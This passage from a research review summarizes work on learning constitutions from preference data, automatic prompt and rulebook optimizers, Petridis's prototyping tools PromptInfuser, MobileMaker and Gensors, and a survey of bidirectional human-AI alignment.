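where pₒ is the annotators' original choices and p_M(c) is the choices that a language model *M* makes when it follows *c*. A model first proposes principles that could explain each choice. The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. It then tests how often each principle picks the reply that the annotator picked, and keeps those that help most. It normally discards any that apply to less than 10% of the pairs.

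To check that the results didn't just reflect the model's existing preferences, the team reversed the choices in AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched the reversed choices 27% of the time. With a constitution learned from 65 pairs, it matched them on 66% of new pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a model has to be capable enough to follow rules that go against its own tendencies.

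The principles can also reveal habits that annotators might not defend. On two large datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a rule to choose the reply that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of the choices it applied to. A rule favouring numbered lists matched 73% on AlpacaEval, though it applied to only about one pair in eight. Findeis and colleagues caution that such rules describe correlations. An annotator may have picked a longer reply because it answered the question more fully, and different constitutions can explain the same choices equally well.

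Clifford, Amir and colleagues, including Findeis, later raised a more basic difficulty in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026). They argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule, because it doesn't specify what to do when the principles conflict. They compared two ways of applying the same list: having a language model read all the principles and choose a reply, and taking a majority vote across the principles. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. Different models also disagreed with each other about which reply an individual principle favoured more often than one model disagreed with itself on a second run.

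Rewriting the weaker principles raised agreement between the two methods to 78%, but the language model's accuracy on new pairs improved by only about one percentage point, to 65.5%. ConstitutionalExperts has the same gap, because its scoring model reads all the rules and returns a label. A reader can inspect the rules but can't tell which ones decided a case.

### Automatic prompts and rulebooks since 2024

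ProTeGi and PromptBreeder are no longer the leading methods. Many recent papers compare their methods with *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which has a model read full records of its attempts, including error messages, and revise the prompt. GEPA keeps prompts that do best on at least some examples, even if their average is lower, and can combine lessons from several of them. Across six tasks, it beat a standard form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

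A prompt that works well for one model may not suit another. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports that GEPA prompts optimised with a DeepSeek model did not reliably help other models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, handwritten prompts did better on both benchmarks. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) had more success with transfer, using reinforcement learning to train a small model to write prompts after seeing ten of another model's attempts. Its prompts also improved models from other families, and on two of three benchmarks they beat prompts from GEPA, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. However, the small model had the advantage of a separate copy trained for each benchmark.

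These systems write prompts in whatever form works, but others still learn lists of rules. The closest to ConstitutionalExperts is *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which does not cite it. Like ConstitutionalExperts, MAC adds, edits or removes one rule at a time, with separate model calls to choose the operation and write the rule. It learns to mark private information in legal, financial and medical documents, and ends up with nine rules on average. Thareja and colleagues report that it beat GEPA and another optimiser, MIPRO, in eight of nine settings.

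Those results look fragile because each test set had only 16 documents. With a mid-sized model on medical records, MAC scored 20.1 out of 100 in the main comparison. In a second experiment, which tested adding retrieved examples to the prompt, it scored about 10 before any examples were added, below both rival methods.

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses the problem of combining rules. Each rule either gives a document a label or abstains, and a fixed order of priority among the labels settles conflicts. The program writes an exception when a rule applies wrongly, and a new rule when no existing one covers a case. One rule for predicting hospital readmissions, for example, flags patients discharged with unstable cancer, except those who are stable and have not started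 treatment.

Because the program applies each rule independently, it can store the answers and test combinations of rules without calling the model again. For *m* rules and *n* documents, it needs about *mn* calls, instead of the about 2ᵐ*n* needed to test every combination as a separate prompt.

With GPT-4.1 mini, these rulebooks matched or beat GEPA on all three of the team's tasks. Fine-tuning a small model on the labels alone beat the rulebooks on all three, by 0.03 to 0.06 in F1. The team matched or beat label-only fine-tuning only when they used the rulebook to train a small model, which then worked without the rules in its prompt. People can still read the rulebook, but they have to trust that the trained model follows it.

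*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) avoids that uncertainty by having a language model write rules that a computer can execute directly. The model learns from labelled examples and from people's comments on existing rules, and revises the rules when they fail on held-out data. Ordinary software then applies the finished rules and gives the same answer whenever the input is the same. The evaluation so far is preliminary and covers text classification and finding names in text, tasks for which executable rules are much easier to write than for conversation.

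## Tools for designers and everyday users, and a survey of alignment research

ConstitutionalExperts needs labelled examples, which a designer sketching a new app doesn't have because nobody has used the app yet. Between 2023 and 2025, Petridis and his Google colleagues published three tools for people in roughly that position. PromptInfuser and MobileMaker let people try out ideas for AI apps, and Gensors lets them set up a camera to watch for something specific at home. With each tool, people work out what they want by running an unfinished version and seeing where it goes wrong.

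### PromptInfuser

Designers often draw an app's screens in Figma, a design program whose mock-ups people can click through but can't type into. If the app relies on a language model, the designer writes the prompt in a separate editor and pastes a good answer into the mock-up. Because the mock-up shows only that answer, the designer can easily miss problems, such as other answers that don't fit the layout.

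In *PromptInfuser*, Petridis, Terry and Cai (2023) describe a Figma plugin that connects the prompt to the screen. They had presented an early version at CHI that spring, after a study with five designers. According to the abstract on Google Research's staff page, it could also send users to different screens depending on what they typed. The fuller paper appeared at the Designing Interactive Systems conference in 2024.

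Suppose a designer is mocking up a music search app. She draws input fields for a request and a decade, and output fields for an artist and a description. Then she writes a prompt containing one worked example, a request for calm working music from the 1970s answered with Brian Eno. She clicks the input fields to link them to places in the prompt. The plugin splits the model's reply at the labels "Artist:" and "Description:" and puts each part in its own field. She then attaches the prompt to a button. A user who types "hip hop" and "1990s" and presses the button might get A Tribe Called Quest, and a second prompt can use that name to suggest three tracks.

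In a study, fourteen professional designers each had 30 minutes to mock up a holiday or recipe app with PromptInfuser, and 30 minutes to mock up the other app with ordinary Figma and a separate prompt editor. Thirteen preferred PromptInfuser. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 6.21 on average for making prototypes that would communicate an idea to colleagues, compared with 4.64 for the separate tools. It also scored significantly higher for efficiency, for closeness to the imagined product, and for anticipating interface and technical problems. The ratings did not differ significantly for mental demand, for judging whether an idea was feasible, or for anticipating unusual inputs.

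With the separate tools, twelve of the fourteen designers drew the screens first and usually filled them with ideal content. They changed little after pasting in the model's answers. With the plugin, they went back and forth between prompt and layout. One designer's recipe prompt often returned three or four dishes when the screen had room for two. The designer said that in the separate editor they would have ignored the extras and copied the right ones. Another asked for a dish that "tastes like a memory", got nonsense, and replaced the open text box with fields for two ingredients and a flavour.

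I find these cases more convincing than the ratings, because they show designers catching faults they would probably have missed. The ratings for communication are only predictions, since no colleagues or customers tried the prototypes.

The plugin's main limit is that it works only with text fields, so a designer can't connect a drop-down menu or a slider to the prompt. It may also encourage people to design around the faults of one model. One participant didn't want to do this because he expected the model's output to improve soon. Others found it tiring to think about the prompt and the layout together. Petridis and colleagues suggest getting each roughly working on its own before joining them, but leave open how a designer would know when to switch.

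### MobileMaker

Many AI apps are meant for people who are out with their phones, so a desktop mock-up tests them poorly. Designers told Petridis, Liu and colleagues that building a working mobile prototype could take engineers weeks or months. Their 2024 paper, *In Situ AI Prototyping*, presents MobileMaker as a quicker way to build one. The tool uses multimodal models, which take in images or sound as well as text.

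In MobileMaker, a designer assembles an app from inputs such as a camera or a text box, a button or timer that runs the model, and outputs that each have their own prompt. The designer can also describe the app in a sentence and have a model assemble it. MobileMaker stores the app as structured text, which a language model can rewrite. Testers open the app on their phones from a link.

A tester types a request for a change, such as "add a dropdown for music genre". MobileMaker determines whether the request concerns a prompt or the app's structure, uses a model to make the change, and summarises it. The tester can switch between the old and new versions before accepting the change, and can send the new version to the designer with an example of its output. Unlike ConstitutionMaker, MobileMaker can turn feedback into changes to the interface as well as the prompt.

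Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried two apps that used photos, one to make playlists and the other to suggest ideas for videos. They spent 25 minutes on each, testing one with MobileMaker while walking around and the other at a desktop computer, where they clicked through a Figma mock-up and tried the prompt on images they found online. They rated MobileMaker higher for giving an authentic experience of the app (5.88 out of 7 against 3.31) and for enjoyment (6.12 against 4.75). It also scored higher for ease of giving feedback, communicating changes and producing feedback that designers could act on, but those differences weren't significant.

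The photos people took were messier than the ones they searched for, and exposed different problems. One tester photographed a carton of milk, hoping for coffee-shop music, and got songs with titles like "Cream". Another photographed colleagues playing a relaxed game of pool after lunch, and the model described the game as competitive. The tester had watched the game, so he or she knew this was wrong, and realised that a single photo might not be enough for the model to judge the mood. At the desktop, a tester who searched for a John Legend album cover got mostly the songs he expected.

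People could also test their own suggestions by revising the app. One tester asked for a full script with every video idea, then found the scripts overwhelming on a phone. The tester said that at a desktop, they would probably have requested the feature without noticing the problem.

The drawback is that testers tended to suggest changes MobileMaker could make, such as another menu or text box. One said, "you're a bit limited by what you can add to the UI". Suggestions in the desktop sessions were often more ambitious. One person wanted the video app built into existing social networks, where it would also write captions. Petridis and colleagues conclude that Figma may be more useful for early ideas and MobileMaker for refining an app.

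This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The paper doesn't give counts for each kind of suggestion, and the two conditions differed in much more than the revision feature. People holding a working app may simply comment on its details. A follow-up study could give everyone the same working app on a phone and let only half revise it.

The model sometimes missed part of a request for several changes, and the researchers occasionally helped testers with revisions. One tester wrote "I want three photos to be considered together", meaning that all three should inform each video idea, but the model produced a separate idea for each photo. The sessions took place mostly in or near offices, so they covered few of the settings where people would use such apps.

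The two designers who had thought up the apps then looked through the revisions for about half an hour. One called them "a more convincing form of feedback" than written requests, which designers can easily dismiss. A request to make playlists from video puzzled them until they saw that the tester had taken a series of photos around a game room. Both found the inputs behind a request useful, though they wanted more of the tester's reasoning.

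### Gensors

Home security cameras usually detect a fixed set of events, such as a parcel delivery. A multimodal model could watch for almost anything the owner can describe, but the description may be hard to write. *Gensors* (Liu, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a toddler "getting into mischief", which might mean unrolling the toilet paper in one home and drawing on a sibling's face in another. The paper credits its first author, Michael Xieyang Liu, and Petridis with equal contributions.

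For the formative study, six designers thought of 47 sensors they would like, and each built one or two at home by writing a single prompt. As they added conditions, the model no longer checked all of them. One designer, trying to detect a messy living room, couldn't get the model to treat a blanket with a pizza pattern as something that belonged on the couch.

Gensors turns each condition into a separate question, called a criterion. In the paper's main example, a parent wants to know if her toddler might damage something. Every three seconds, the program sends the model the latest three frames from her webcam. At first the sensor treats a pile of laundry as at risk, though she doesn't mind him playing with it, and misses a wedding photo he often tries to reach. She asks for suggested criteria, which come four at a time, and adds one of her own about open drinks.

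Each criterion has a green or red marker and a short explanation, so she can see which one is failing. When the sensor keeps missing objects that might fall, she adds pictures of such objects to that criterion. She also has trouble describing which books he shouldn't tear up, so she shows the camera some of her books and some of his. The model then proposes ways to tell them apart, such as the large pictures on the covers of children's books. Gensors also suggests two situations to test for every criterion.

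A fast model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, answers all the questions at the same time. A stronger one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then decides from the answers whether the scene passes. Users can replace this last step with a fixed rule requiring a scene to meet either all the criteria or at least one.

Liu and colleagues contrast this with ConstitutionMaker, which puts all the principles into one prompt, making it hard to see what each one does. Gensors solves part of that problem by showing the answer to each question. But unless the user chooses a fixed rule for combining those answers, the user has only the model's own explanation of how it combined them.

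Twelve technology workers then used Gensors and a single-prompt editor at home, for 25 minutes each. They made one sensor for a cluttered desk and one for dangers to a toddler. The table gives their average ratings out of seven.

| Question | Gensors | Single prompt | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the sensor | 6.26 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Understanding what the model can detect | 6.08 | 4.17 | Yes |
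| Thinking through and communicating requirements | 6.42 | 4.17 | Yes |
| Testing the sensor | 6.25 | 4.95 | No |

One participant using the single prompt kept adding exceptions for her phone, her pens and one glass, and eventually said she had "gone too far down this rabbit hole". Another participant, using Gensors, turned off every criterion except the one that counted objects. He saw that it had counted at least eight objects and still rated the desk tidy, so he set the limit at four.

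The criteria Gensors suggested also helped participants notice things they had missed. Many hadn't thought of uncovered electrical outlets as a danger, for example. However, one participant found the suggestions "too easy to say yes to", and the ready-made reasons in ConstitutionMaker carry the same risk.

Hallucinations, in which a model reports something that isn't there, caused trouble with both tools. The model told one participant there was a stuffed animal on her desk, and she added a line to the prompt saying she didn't have any. When it compared a participant's example images of a bedroom, it proposed checking whether the toilet lid was closed, although the room had no toilet. Some errors were useful. The model warned one man that a toddler could fall out of his windows, and although they were shut, he decided the sensor should cover open windows.

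The sensors also "flickered", classifying the same desk as cluttered in one check and uncluttered in the next, with a different explanation each time. Three participants took this as a sign that the model was uncertain and that they should refine their instructions. One of them looked at several recent answers together to see which result was more common.

That is a sensible way to use the flickering, but it can mislead. In Gensors, Liu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 for the individual criteria and 0.8 for the final verdict, so some changes of verdict may have come from the higher temperature and not from a badly worded criterion. They suggest that a future version could ask the same question several times and take a majority vote.

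The study's most important limit is that it didn't measure how often the finished sensors were right. A wrong answer about a messy desk does little harm, but a parent relying on a toddler alarm needs to know how often it misses a danger. Participants also only imagined being new parents, and some said they were unfamiliar with the situation. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes about what is in a room than the 2024 models in the study, but someone will still have to tell them that the pizza blanket belongs on the couch.

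### The survey of alignment research

People using Gensors had to learn what the model could and couldn't see. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) treat that kind of learning as part of alignment, a term that usually means making AI systems do what people intend without harmful side effects. Hua Shen of the University of Michigan led the survey, whose 24 authors include Petridis and Terry.

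The team started with 34,213 papers, mostly from conferences in human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning between January 2019 and January 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,136, and the team selected 411 for detailed review. Two people classified each paper, and they agreed 78% of the time.

The survey divides the research into two directions. "Aligning AI to humans" covers which values people want AI to follow, how people express those values (through written principles, ratings, conversations or sketches), and how developers build them into a system. "Aligning humans to AI" covers how people learn to understand and question AI, and how they and society change in response to it. For example, someone might learn when to distrust a model's answer, or an organisation might audit a system it already uses.

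Shen and colleagues define the second direction to include helping people criticise AI as well as work with it, although its name could suggest that people should simply adapt to whatever AI does. A more serious problem is that it also covers education, job losses and regulation, and it's hard to say what would count as failing to align people with AI across all of those areas.

In their survey, Shen and colleagues found that machine learning researchers mostly collect ratings and rankings to train models, while HCI researchers study many other ways for people to express what they want. Developers use few of these other methods in training. The team also found little work on indirect feedback, such as the options people discard, or on teaching people general skills for using AI. The survey covers research up to early 2024, mainly on text, because the team excluded most work on images, speech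 and robots.

Petridis was one of ten team members working under Shen and two team leads. According to the list of contributions, he selected and classified some of the papers, helped develop the analysis of interaction and the ideas for future work, and helped write the part on how people perceive and understand AI. The survey names existential risk as one of five challenges for alignment, but attributes the concern to "some AI researchers". Because the framework was a group effort, his authorship is little evidence of how serious he thinks that risk is.

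### Other papers and public statements

Petridis also co-authored LinguisticLens (IEEE VIS 2023), which Google Research describes as a visualisation tool that groups texts with similar grammar, wording or meaning to find repetition in datasets written by language models. In August 2025, he and 16 others, including his former advisor Lydia Chilton, posted *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, according to dblp. The PromptInfuser and Gensors papers both recommend longitudinal studies, which follow people over time, as a next step after their single-session experiments.

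His views on AI are known mainly from his papers, which discuss control in terms of whether users can get a system to do what they want. On his staff page, he says he is researching "how we can best make use of large, generative models".
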